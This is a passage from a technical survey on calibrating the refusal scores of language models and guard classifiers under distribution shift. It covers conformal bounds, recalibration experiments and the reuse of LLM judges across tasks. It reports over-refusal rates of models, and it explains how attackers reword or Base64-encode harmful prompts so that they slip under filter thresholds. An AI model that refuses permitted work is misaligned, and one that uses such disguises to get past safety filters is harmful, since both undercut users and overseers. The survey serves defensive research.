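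Across three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, the average refusal rate fell from 29.5% to 19.2% on harmless prompts and stayed at about 99.5% on malicious ones. Always subtracting, instead of switching between adding and subtracting, lowered the rate on harmless prompts further, to 14.8%, but also lowered the rate on malicious prompts to 97.5%.

Those models refused nearly every malicious prompt before any correction, and the method depends on this. If the ordinary run is about to answer a harmful request, its most likely token differs from that of the refusing run. The method treats this disagreement as a sign of over-refusal and pushes the model further towards answering. This is probably why Chang and colleagues got much worse results with their smaller models. The refusal rate on HarmBench prompts fell from 68% to 58% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 67% to 52% for Llama-3.2-3B, while over-refusal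 on OR-Bench fell by only 2 or 3 points. For Qwen3-4B, over-refusal rose slightly.

### Changing what the model reads

The simplest fixes change the prompt or the model's attention to it, leaving the score and the decoding unchanged. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built the Exaggerated Safety Benchmark (XSB), whose harmless prompts are annotated with the words that trigger refusals. A companion benchmark does the same for multi-turn conversations, where they found exaggerated refusals especially pronounced. To find the trigger words in a prompt, they used explanation methods, which estimate how much each word contributed to a model's output. They then tried three remedies on four Llama models: telling the model to ignore the trigger word, rephrasing the prompt without it, and attention steering, which changes how much weight the model gives the word while processing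 the prompt.

Yuan and colleagues report that all three substantially increased compliance with safe prompts while preserving robust safety protections. The remedies rely on the rest of the prompt to reveal a harmful request. Telling the model to ignore "kill" is harmless when the question is about a Python process, but when it is about a person, the model is told to disregard the most informative word. Attackers can also rephrase prompts themselves to get forbidden answers, so a system that rewords prompts automatically may do some of that work for them.

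### What each correction can change

The last column of the table lists the condition most likely to fail when prompts change.

| Correction | What an engineer needs | What it can change | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled prompts | How extreme the scores are, but not their order | One temperature suits all prompts |
| Platt scaling | Labelled prompts | How extreme the scores are and which label they favour, but not their order | A given score means the same risk in later prompts |
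| Contextual calibration | One content-free input | Which label the scores favour, but not their order | An unbiased classifier gives a meaningless prompt 0.5 |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled prompts | Which label the scores favour, but not their order within a batch | About half the batch is harmful |
| Threshold or bias on a refusal token | A model fine-tuned with the token, and labelled prompts | The balance between over-refusal and under-refusal, overall or by category | The token's probability ranks new requests as well as old ones |
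| RISA | 1,188 labelled prompts for the probe and 350 for calibration | Individual replies in both directions, though it adds refusals more reliably than it removes them | The probe still separates new prompts, and they resemble the calibration set |
| Adding a refusal vector | Harmful and harmless prompts | The overall tendency to refuse | One direction in the activations controls refusal and little else |
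| Removing a false-refusal vector | 128 prompts each of harmful, harmless and pseudo-harmful kinds | Which prompts the model refuses, including their order | False refusals share a direction that true refusals do not need |
| Energy Landscape Steering | 2,000 labelled prompts and tuning for each model | Which prompts the model refuses, including their order | The network's gradient still points the right way for new activations |
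| Adaptive contrastive decoding | Two settings and no examples | The opening tokens of a reply, mainly to reduce over-refusal | The model already refuses harmful prompts unaided |
| Prompt-level fixes | The trigger words in each prompt | The words the model reads or attends to | The remaining words reveal a harmful request |

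## Mathematical guarantees and the conditions they need

A proof about a threshold or a rescaled score applies to any language model, as long as the prompts meet the proof's conditions. Most of these proofs are short. Checking whether later prompts meet the conditions is harder, and an attacker has a strong incentive to write prompts that don't.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Suppose an engineer replaces every refusal score $s(x)$ with $g(s(x))$, where $g$ is strictly increasing. For any harmful prompt $x_1$ and any harmless prompt $x_0$,

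$$s(x_1) > s(x_0) \iff g(s(x_1)) > g(s(x_0)),$$

and equal scores stay equal. AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so it stays the same.

Every threshold on the new score matches one on the old, so the operator gains no new combinations of error rates. For example, if no threshold on the old score keeps both error rates at or below 5%, no threshold on the new score will.

Temperature scaling of a two-class score does not change decisions made at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing log-odds by a positive temperature never changes their sign. Platt scaling can change these decisions because it also adds an offset $b$ to the log-odds. With slope $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, the threshold on the original scale rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and the system starts answering prompts scoring between these values.

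Temperature scaling can change how a guard model with three labels ranks prompts. Suppose that for prompt A, the raw output for "unsafe" is 0.5 above the one for "safe", and the third label has negligible probability. For prompt B, the raw output for "unsafe" is 1.5 above each of the other two. At a temperature of 1, the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.62 for A and 0.69 for B. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.56 and 0.51, so the order reverses.

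Rescaling can still make a two-class score more truthful, up to a limit. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, split a classifier's squared error into a calibration error and a remainder. For two classes, let $c(x)$ be the share of harmful prompts among all those with the same score as $x$. The Brier score is then

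$$\mathbb{E}\,(s-y)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,(s-c)^2 + \mathbb{E}\,[c(1-c)].$$

A strictly increasing $g$ does not change which prompts share a score, so it can reduce only the first term. For example, if a score has two values, each covering half the prompts, and 60% of the high-scoring prompts and 40% of the low-scoring ones are harmful, the second term is 0.24. Perfect recalibration therefore leaves a Brier score of 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from scoring every prompt 0.5.

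### When the share of harmful prompts changes

Label shift has an exact repair. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a prompt with a given score is harmful equal the odds of harm in the traffic as a whole, multiplied by how much more common that score is among harmful prompts than among harmless ones. Under label shift only the overall odds change. If the harmful share moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a calibrated probability $p$ becomes $p'$, where

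$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

This prior correction adds the same constant to every log-odds score, so it is Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and does not change the ranking of the scores.

The table shows how a filter that refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones would handle 100,000 prompts at two levels of harmful traffic.

| | 10% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
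|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 9,000 | 90 |
| Harmless prompts | 90,000 | 99,900 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 1,800 | 1,998 |
| Harmful share of all refusals | 83% | 4.3% |

The filter makes each kind of error at the same rate in both columns, but in the 0.1% column about 22 of every 23 refused prompts are harmless. The formula gives the same answer: the overall odds that a prompt is harmful fall from 1:9 to 1:999, a factor of 111, which reduces the odds that a refused prompt is harmful from 5:1 to about 0.045:1. To refuse only prompts that are more likely harmful than not, an operator would have to raise the threshold on the old probability from 0.5 to 0.991, and would miss more attacks as a result.

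The correction needs an estimate of $\pi'$. If the operator knows both error rates, the overall refusal rate $r$ supplies one, because

$$\pi' = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When attacks are rare, the estimate is fragile. Suppose the real false-positive rate in the 0.1% column is 2.1%, and the operator still believes it is 2%. The estimated harmful share comes out at 0.21%, more than double the truth.

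### When the prompts change but their labels do not

Under covariate shift, an engineer can estimate an error rate on new traffic from old labels. Let $p(x)$ be how often a prompt occurs in the fitting data, $q(x)$ how often it occurs later, and $L(x,y)$ the loss, for example 1 for a wrongful refusal and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[L] = \sum_{x,y} q(x)P(y\mid x)L(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,P(y\mid x)L(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)L],$$

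with $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. This is importance weighting. It requires unchanged labels, because the same $P(y\mid x)$ appears on both sides. It also requires overlapping inputs: every prompt that occurs later must have had some chance of appearing in the fitting data, or the ratio divides by zero.

Suppose the fitting data contain 900 harmless prompts from general chat and 100 from programming, and a filter wrongly refuses 1% of the chat prompts and 10% of the programming prompts. Its false-positive rate on this sample is 1.9%. If half of later harmless traffic is programming, each chat prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each programming prompt gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted false-positive rate is 5.5%, and the engineer can raise the threshold before anyone labels new prompts.

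Large weights make such estimates noisy, because a few prompts then carry most of the total. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a popular rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the 1,000 prompts above, $\hat n$ is 360. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been about programming, each of those 10 would have a weight of 50 and $\hat n$ would be about 40.

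Worst-case bounds can imply a larger loss of sample size than this rule of thumb. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and about 0.99 everywhere else. Any bound that scales with the largest weight effectively makes the calibration set about 21 times smaller. But because the weights average to 1, that region must hold less than 0.1% of the fitting data, so by the rule of thumb, less than a third of the sample is lost.

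Nobody knows $p$ and $q$ for natural-language prompts. Park and colleagues estimate the weights by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives a prompt a probability $g$ of being old, the weight is $(1-g)/g$, so a $g$ of 0.2 means a weight of 4. Mistakes in $g$ matter most where the weights are large. Their error bound multiplies the second classifier's excess error by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. For $U = 20$ that factor is about 194,000, so the bound is of little use unless the old and new prompts are already similar.

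*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that guarantees are much harder to certify when the weights are unknown. It studies a question-answering system that must answer at least a set share of new queries and keep the share of wrong answers below a limit. If an operator knows only an upper bound on the weights, no method can certify both requirements across all shifts within that bound, however much data it has. In simulations of 1,024 settings, the paper's method certified 583 with the true weights and 8 with estimated ones, without a violation in either case. The 8 certifications with estimated weights relied on an extra assumption about the structure of the shift.

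### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration assumes exchangeability: the calibration prompts and the new prompt are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution satisfy this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove a general result that covers missed attacks as a special case. Given $n$ harmful calibration prompts and a target miss rate $\alpha$, the operator picks the highest threshold $t$ for which

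$$\frac{(\text{calibration prompts scoring below } t) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

RISA sets its allow threshold $t$ by this rule. A new harmful prompt's score is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ gaps between calibration scores, so it falls below $t$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

The "+1" limits the guarantee a small sample can support. No threshold meets a 5% target with fewer than 19 harmful prompts in the sample, or a 0.1% target with fewer than 999. In either case, the operator's only safe option is to refuse everything.

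The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) calculate in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* that with 500 examples and a 10% target, 48% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true error rate is above 10%. The excess is usually small at that sample size, but an operator with only one calibration set can't tell whether it produced such a threshold.

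A guarantee on average error also depends on which prompts the average covers. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, a system with no filter wrongly answers only 0.1% of all prompts, so it meets a 1% limit on that error across all traffic. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports this dilution in AI agents that send emails and make payments. On one benchmark, a threshold calibrated to a 10% limit on violations across all fields of the agents' actions had an overall violation rate of only 2.9%, but it let through every attacked field that named a recipient or other target. Calibrating on harmful cases alone avoids the problem, because the guarantee then does not depend on how common attacks are.

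The general proof also requires that making a correction stricter never increases the error. Thresholds meet this condition because lowering one can only reduce misses. Steering vectors may not, since a stronger one could produce more harmful answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the condition fails, the true error can be almost as bad as possible. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) partly solves this problem for an engineer choosing from a fixed list of settings. With 100 settings and 1,000 calibration examples, the expected error can exceed the target by at most 5.6 percentage points, or 1.8 points with 10,000 examples.

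### The total-variation bound

When exchangeability fails, the guarantee weakens by a definite amount. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a short proof of how it enters. Fix a threshold $t$. A miss is the event that a harmful prompt scores below $t$, and the old and new distributions, $P$ and $Q$, give this event probabilities that differ by at most $\text{TV}(P,Q)$. Averaging over calibration sets gives

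$$\Pr\nolimits_{Q}(\text{miss}) \le \alpha + \text{TV}(P,Q).$$

With a target miss rate of 0.05 and a distance of 0.30, the miss rate is therefore at most 0.35. It can reach that bound. Suppose a threshold catches 95 of 100 harmful prompts, and attackers then reword 30 of those 95 so that they score below it. The system now misses those 30 as well as the original 5, for a miss rate of 0.35.

Some shifts do less damage than their size suggests. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, point out that the distance between the scores matters, not the distance between the inputs. If harmful prompts change topic but keep the same distribution of scores, the miss rate doesn't change. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,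 which is often much smaller. This replacement doesn't help in the example of the 30 reworded prompts, where both distances are at least 0.30 because the attackers moved all 30 across the threshold.

Other published versions of the bound are looser. Barber and colleagues allow for data that drift over time, but for independent examples their general bound can add as much as twice the distance. The version by Angelopoulos and colleagues adds the distance once for every calibration example, so 100 examples at a distance of 0.30 would give an upper limit of 30.05, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

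An operator can seldom calculate the bound on missed attacks, because measuring the distance requires labelled harmful prompts from the new distribution. An operator with such prompts can measure the miss rate directly. Correia and Louizos derive related bounds from unlabelled data, using the lowest and highest scores that any label could give each input, but they warn that these bounds may be loose.

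The best worked example is outside language-model refusals. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) describes a screening system for companies that make DNA to order. The system scores how hazardous a requested protein looks, using its similarity to known toxins, ratings from five language models and a comparison of text descriptions. Hasan left out one biological family of toxins at a time, set the threshold on the others with a 5% target miss rate, and tested on the family left out. The system missed no hazards in ten such tests, though the estimated distances between the left-out family and the others, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, only guaranteed miss rates of at most 24% to 49%.

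The ceilings and the perfect record are both less informative than they look. Hasan estimated the distances by sorting scores into 50 bins, and says the result is a coarse approximation, not an upper bound. With 15 to 87 orders in each test, a histogram this fine would show a sizeable distance even between two samples from the same source. The test with the largest distance had only five hazards, and catching all five is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%.

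The same experiments show that a guarantee on misses can cause many false alarms when a score discriminates badly. With similarity to known toxins as the only signal, the score did not separate hazards in an unfamiliar family from harmless proteins. The conformal rule met the guarantee by setting the threshold so low that the system flagged every harmless order in all ten tests.

### Weighted, online and anytime-valid versions

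Weighted conformal calibration applies importance weights to the calibration scores. For a new prompt $x$, the operator chooses the highest threshold at which

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x_i)<t\} + w(x)}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha.$$

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the idea on measurements of aircraft-wing noise, using prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary calibration achieved 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting brought coverage back to 90.8%, though results varied more from trial to trial because the effective sample was smaller. The researchers knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

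In a refusal system, this rule would penalize unfamiliar prompts. Suppose 100 harmful calibration prompts have a total weight of 100 and the target is 5%. Any new prompt with a weight above 5.3 uses up the whole error budget by itself, so no threshold satisfies the inequality and the system has to refuse. The guarantee on missed attacks still holds, but the system also refuses harmless prompts with weights that high.

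Barber and colleagues fix the weights in advance instead of estimating them, for example by making each calibration example count 1% less than the next more recent one. This limits the damage from gradual drift because the total-variation penalty then depends mostly on recent examples, which resemble the new one. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to losses other than a simple miss. Discounting older examples reduces the effective sample size. With a 1% discount, the weights never add up to more than 99, so no amount of data supports a target below 1%. The operator also needs a continuing supply of newly labelled harmful prompts.

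Online methods learn from their own mistakes. Barber and colleagues describe one by Gibbs and Candès, which compares the error rate so far with the target and adjusts the level used for the next prediction. A simple version acts on the threshold itself. After the $k$-th labelled harmful prompt, set

$$t_{k+1} = t_k - \eta\,(m_k - \alpha),$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if the system missed the prompt and 0 if it refused it. Adding up the first $K$ steps gives

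$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k - \alpha = \frac{t_1 - t_{K+1}}{\eta K}.$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range, because it rises when it is below 0 and nothing is missed, and falls when it is above 1 and everything is missed. The average miss rate over $K$ labelled prompts is therefore within $(1+\eta)/(\eta K)$ of the target. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $K = 1{,}000$, the bound is 2.1 percentage points.

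This proof assumes nothing about where the prompts come from, so it holds even against an attacker who watches the threshold and adapts. But it controls only the long-run average, so attacks can succeed more often than that for a while. It also does not limit wrongful refusals, so the threshold may fall until the system refuses almost everyone.

Each time an operator collects more labels and resets the threshold, the new threshold may exceed the target error. Hultberg and colleagues prove that ordinary conformal thresholds will do so repeatedly as the sample grows. Their anytime-valid method adds a safety margin so that every threshold meets the target with a probability of, for example, at least 90%. With a 5% target, their formula requires at least 111 labelled harmful prompts before the system can answer any prompt, compared with 19 for the ordinary rule. With 1,000 prompts, the chosen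 threshold may miss no more than 2.6% of them. The basic guarantee assumes that all prompts come from one distribution. Under shift, the method requires the true importance weights, and Hultberg and colleagues leave the effect of wrong weights as an open question.

These methods need feedback that is scarce for refusal decisions, because the most useful labels are for attacks that nobody noticed. At 0.1% harmful traffic, the filter in the earlier table misses 10 attacks among about 97,900 answered prompts. Reviewers sampling answered prompts at random would read almost 10,000 on average to find one missed attack. If they label only refused prompts, no label can record a missed attack, and the online rule keeps raising the threshold while real attacks get through.

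### Why a disguised prompt defeats these repairs

Suppose a request $x$ scores 0.9, and an attacker encodes or rewords it as $x'$, which scores 0.1. The request is as harmful as before, so the system should still refuse it. But such attacks change how often prompts with a given score are harmful. If 100 of 10,000 earlier prompts scoring about 0.1 were harmful, adding 900 disguised requests raises the harmful share at that score from 1% to about 9%.

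An engineer with fresh labels can accurately recalibrate a score of 0.1 to a probability of 9%. Recalibration still can't separate the 1,000 harmful prompts from the 9,900 harmless ones, because they all have the same score and any function of it gives them the same value. The system must therefore answer all of them or refuse all of them.

Importance weighting fails whether the weights are computed on whole prompts or on scores. With whole prompts, the labels are unchanged, but nothing like $x'$ appeared in the fitting data, so the required weight is infinite. With scores, the old and new data overlap, but the share of harmful prompts at a given score has changed, so the old labels no longer apply. Prior correction fails because the harmful prompts now have a different distribution of scores. If a filter used to miss 5% of harmful prompts and attackers now disguise every request well enough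 to score below the threshold, the total-variation distance between the old and new distributions of harmful scores is at least 0.95, and the total-variation bound allows a miss rate of 100%. Once someone labels the misses, an online method lowers the threshold until it also refuses the harmless prompts that score 0.1.

A better score could still tell $x'$ apart. For instance, Base64 text is easy to recognise, and a system could decode it before scoring it. This requires changing how the score is computed, because a new threshold or a rescaling of the existing score cannot separate $x'$.

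Angelopoulos and colleagues give a guarantee that covers an attacker who chooses from a set of changes listed in advance. The operator applies every listed rewording to each harmful calibration prompt, keeps each prompt's lowest score, and calibrates on those scores. The miss rate then stays within the target on average, even if the attacker knows the threshold and always picks the best rewording on the list. The proof doesn't cover rewordings that aren't on the list. The guarantee also applies only to a single request, so an attacker who can try many different requests has a better chance of getting one through.

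The total-variation bound also holds against attackers, but only if the distance is measured using the prompts they actually send. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) uses the same inequality for strategic classification, the study of people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier. The error after people respond is at most the error on a predicted response plus the distance between the predicted and actual responses. A refusal system would need an equally good prediction of what attackers will write next.

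These theorems show that thresholds and rescaling fail if attackers can give harmful prompts the scores of harmless ones. They don't show that such a disguise exists for every classifier, or how long an attacker would need to find one. That has to be tested on each system, and good test results are not a guarantee. Rahman and colleagues report that their thresholds stayed within budget in all eight shifted conditions they summarise, and also under adaptive attacks. But the attackers picked the least detectable of several working prompts and did not use gradient-based optimisation, a stronger search method. Rahman and colleagues describe the results under shift as "empirical budget compliance", and call a threshold certified only under exchangeability or after recalibration on the new conditions.

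## Recalibration experiments on classifiers and language-model judges

Proofs about calibration describe what could go wrong under a given condition, but it takes experiments to measure how much an ordinary change in the data worsens calibration. Most of these experiments use image classifiers, because a researcher can blur a labelled photograph by a set amount and keep the label. The researcher fits a calibrator on unaltered images, freezes it, and measures ECE or the Brier score on the altered ones.

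### Temperature scaling and ensembles

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of this kind. They applied 16 types of corruption, at five intensities each, to two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested handwritten digits rotated or moved sideways, newsgroup posts on topics absent from training, and 37 million online-advertising records in which they replaced category labels at random.

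The main alternative to temperature scaling was a deep ensemble, which averaged the predicted probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. The predictions of such networks tend to differ on unfamiliar inputs, and averaging them then lowers the confidence.

At low corruption intensities, temperature scaling and ensembles had similarly low ECE. As the corruption grew, the ECE of the temperature-scaled classifiers rose sharply above that of the ensembles. Temperature scaling was still much better than no correction on the photographs, but on the advertising data it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one, but ensembling isn't a post-hoc correction because it requires training extra networks.

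Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, argue that calibration fails under shift because a fitted temperature reflects how often the classifier was wrong on the calibration data. When they changed the ratio of wrong to right predictions in the calibration set but kept the test set the same, calibration on the test set got worse. Suppose a temperature brings average confidence to 79% on images that the classifier gets right 79% of the time. If fog then cuts accuracy to 50% but average confidence only to 70%, the unchanged temperature leaves the classifier 20 points overconfident.

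### When recalibration makes things worse

The classifiers of 2019 were mostly overconfident. Some later ones start out underconfident, and recalibrating them can remove a useful margin. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer ImageNet models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer). They fitted four calibrators on a tenth of the ordinary ImageNet validation images, then tested them on 19 corruptions at five severities and on two sets of unaltered but unfamiliar photographs.

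On ordinary images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. The newer models still benefited at severities 1 and 2. At severities 4 and 5, all four calibrators made EVA's calibration worse than leaving it uncalibrated. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5.

The underconfidence explains how this can happen. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time and its confidence averages 77%. Temperature scaling raises the average confidence to 86%. A severe corruption then lowers accuracy by 26 points but confidence by only 16. Accuracy is now 60%, so the uncorrected model is almost perfectly calibrated at 61% confidence, while the recalibrated model is overconfident by 10 points.

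The pattern has exceptions. ResNet and the Vision Transformer still improved on both sets of unfamiliar photographs, and recalibration barely affected Swin on any dataset. ConvNeXt improved on the milder set, ImageNet-V2, and got worse on the harder one, ImageNet-A, while EVA got worse on both. Even when recalibration made them worse, the newer models had lower ECE than the older ones, so the choice of model mattered more than which calibrator was used.

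A new kind of harmful request is more like an unseen subtype of a familiar image category than like a blurred photograph. An example of such a subtype is a new breed shown to a dog detector. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperatures on familiar subtypes and applied them to unseen ones. For a ResNet-50, this lowered ECE on the unseen subtypes by 18% to 57%, depending on the dataset. The smallest reduction was from 21.7% to 17.8%, while ECE on the familiar subtypes was 1.4%. No architecture closed the gap between familiar and unseen subtypes on any of the four datasets. Similarly, in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling only partly reduced Mistral-7B's overconfidence on unfamiliar data.

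### Satellite images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers built much like activation probes, with a linear classifier applied to the internal features of a large, frozen image model. They used four land-image datasets and 16 image models, some pretrained on satellite or aerial images and others on everyday photographs. They fitted each temperature on 400 clean images, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

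On clean images, both groups of models had an average ECE below 0.04. At cloud severity 3, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and temperature scaling did not reduce average ECE. With scaling, ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite and aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Some models stayed better calibrated under corruption. Swin-Tiny, an everyday-image model, had an uncorrected ECE of only 0.09 under the same cloud, and 13 of the 16 models stayed below 0.2 under motion blur of severity 3. But the ranking by clean ECE was almost unrelated to the ranking under cloud (rank correlation 0.07), so a developer could not have picked the robust models from clean data.

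Ensembles helped less here than in the 2019 experiments. For one model, Prithvi, an ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. Ensembles probably helped less because Lehmann and colleagues trained five linear classifiers on the same frozen features, whereas Ovadia and colleagues trained whole networks. Classifiers given the same distorted features vary less in their predictions. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that represents its own uncertainty, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

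The most serious damage was to the ranking of images by confidence, which a better temperature can't repair. Lehmann and colleagues let each classifier abstain on its least confident 10% of images, which should raise accuracy on the rest. As the cloud thickened, the gain in accuracy shrank towards zero because confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Language-model judges

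A language-model judge scores another model's answers. A system that accepts answers above some score is applying a threshold, as in refusal, and it is just as tempting to fit the calibrator on one task and reuse it on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested such reuse with 13 judges on eight tasks: mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, finding answers in a passage, two kinds of yes-or-no question, summarising, coding, and questions that tend to elicit false answers.

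Each task had 40 items. A small language model wrote the answers, and fixed rules decided whether they were right, for example by running code against its tests. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the candidate answer, and replied with a number from 0 to 1. For each transfer, Afrin and Shihab used 24 items from one task for fitting and 24 from a new task for testing, and kept the new task's other 16 as a small labelled sample. Eight open judges and 56 ordered pairs of tasks gave 448 transfers. Five stronger judges and a second answer-writing model brought the total to 1,176.

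Isotonic regression and beta calibration fit more flexible curves than Platt scaling. The table covers the first 448. Its last column gives the share of transfers in which the calibrator worsened the Brier score.

| Calibrator | Labels used | Brier score | ECE | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.414 | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from one other task | 0.267 | 0.281 | 13% |
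| Platt scaling | 24 from one other task | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Beta calibration | 24 from one other task | 0.368 | 0.375 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from one other task | 0.336 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Importance-weighted Platt scaling | 24 from one other task | 0.362 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with label-shift correction | 24 from one other task | 0.437 | 0.439 | 49% |
| Pooled temperature scaling | 168 from seven other tasks | 0.251 | 0.271 | 17% |
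| Temperature scaling on the new task | 16 from the new task | 0.243 | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt scaling on the new task | 16 from the new task | 0.278 | 0.257 | 12% |

Calibrating on sixteen labels from the new task worked better than using any calibrator that relied on other tasks. The same was true for the second set of answers. When Afrin and Shihab reshuffled the items ten times, temperature scaling on the new task came first or tied for first every time.

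Most of the improvement, however, comes from pulling very overconfident raw scores towards 0.5. A judge that answered 0.5 every time would have a Brier score of 0.25, and only one row of the table beats that, by a small margin. The judges' average AUROC was 0.61, so the scores contained little information to begin with.

Platt scaling fitted on another task did more harm to stronger judges. Four open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an uncorrected Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling from another task worsened it to 0.317 and did harm in 55% of transfers, whereas 16 labels from the new task improved it to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one commercial judge, the scores were 0.232 uncorrected, 0.284 with Platt scaling from another task and 0.180 with labels from the new one. The commercial results cover a single judge and 56 transfers, but they show the same pattern as the results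 for the open judges.

Platt scaling probably did worse than temperature scaling because its offset reflects how often answers were right on the old task, and that share changes from task to task. In a fifth of the fits, the slope also fell almost to zero, so the calibrated judge gave nearly every answer the same score.

### What accuracy gaps failed to reveal

The accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of correct answers on the old and new tasks, was a weak predictor of bad transfer. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second model's answers, the correlation was 0.09. Afrin and Shihab note that measuring the gap on the same labels as the outcome would have inflated the correlation to 0.44. The judge's raw Brier score on the 16 new-task labels was a more reliable predictor.

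They also give a small example in which the accuracy gap fails to detect miscalibration. On the old task, half the answers score 0.25 and half score 0.75, and both scores are calibrated, so half the answers are right. On the new task, the scores have the same distribution, but answers scoring 0.25 are right 75% of the time and answers scoring 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Half the answers are still right, so the accuracy gap is zero, but every probability is wrong by 0.5 and AUROC has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25.

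Unlabelled data from the new task would not help, because the scores look exactly as they did before. Afrin and Shihab prove this more generally. For example, if all new answers look alike and either 25% or 75% of them are right, any method without new labels must output the same probability in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Methods that use only unlabelled data therefore need an assumption about the labels.

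Importance weighting and label-shift correction both rely on common assumptions that failed on these tasks. A classifier trained to tell the two tasks' questions apart typically did so perfectly, so the old and new inputs lacked the overlap that importance weighting needs. The resulting weights were nearly equal, and weighted Platt scaling gave the same results as ordinary Platt scaling. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which normally indicates healthy weights but here meant that the weighting had no effect. Weighting did help when Afrin and Shihab constructed an overlapping shift that Platt scaling alone could not handle, lowering the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. Label-shift correction likewise helped on artificial label shift but did harm on the real tasks.

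A formal test that used the accuracy gap to identify bad calibrators rejected none with 16 labels per task. With 1,024, it rejected 12.8% of the calibrators that were off by more than 0.10 on average. A developer with a few labels does better to refit the calibrator with them than to run this test.

Better probabilities did not guarantee better decisions either. In one test, the system accepted an answer if its score was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, for a penalty of 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on pooled data from the other tasks pushed many scores below the threshold and cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. Afrin and Shihab report that the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The fall in acceptances is the firmer result, because if a wrong acceptance carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty can't exceed 0.685 when the system accepts 37% of answers and abstains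 on the rest.

Each transfer has only 24 test items, so no single transfer result is reliable, and the averages come from only eight tasks. The judges also output their scores as text, and one produced no readable number for 21% of items. Those items received a score of 0.5, although leaving them out changed little. A guard model's score comes from its output probabilities and may behave better.

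### Repairs and what they cost

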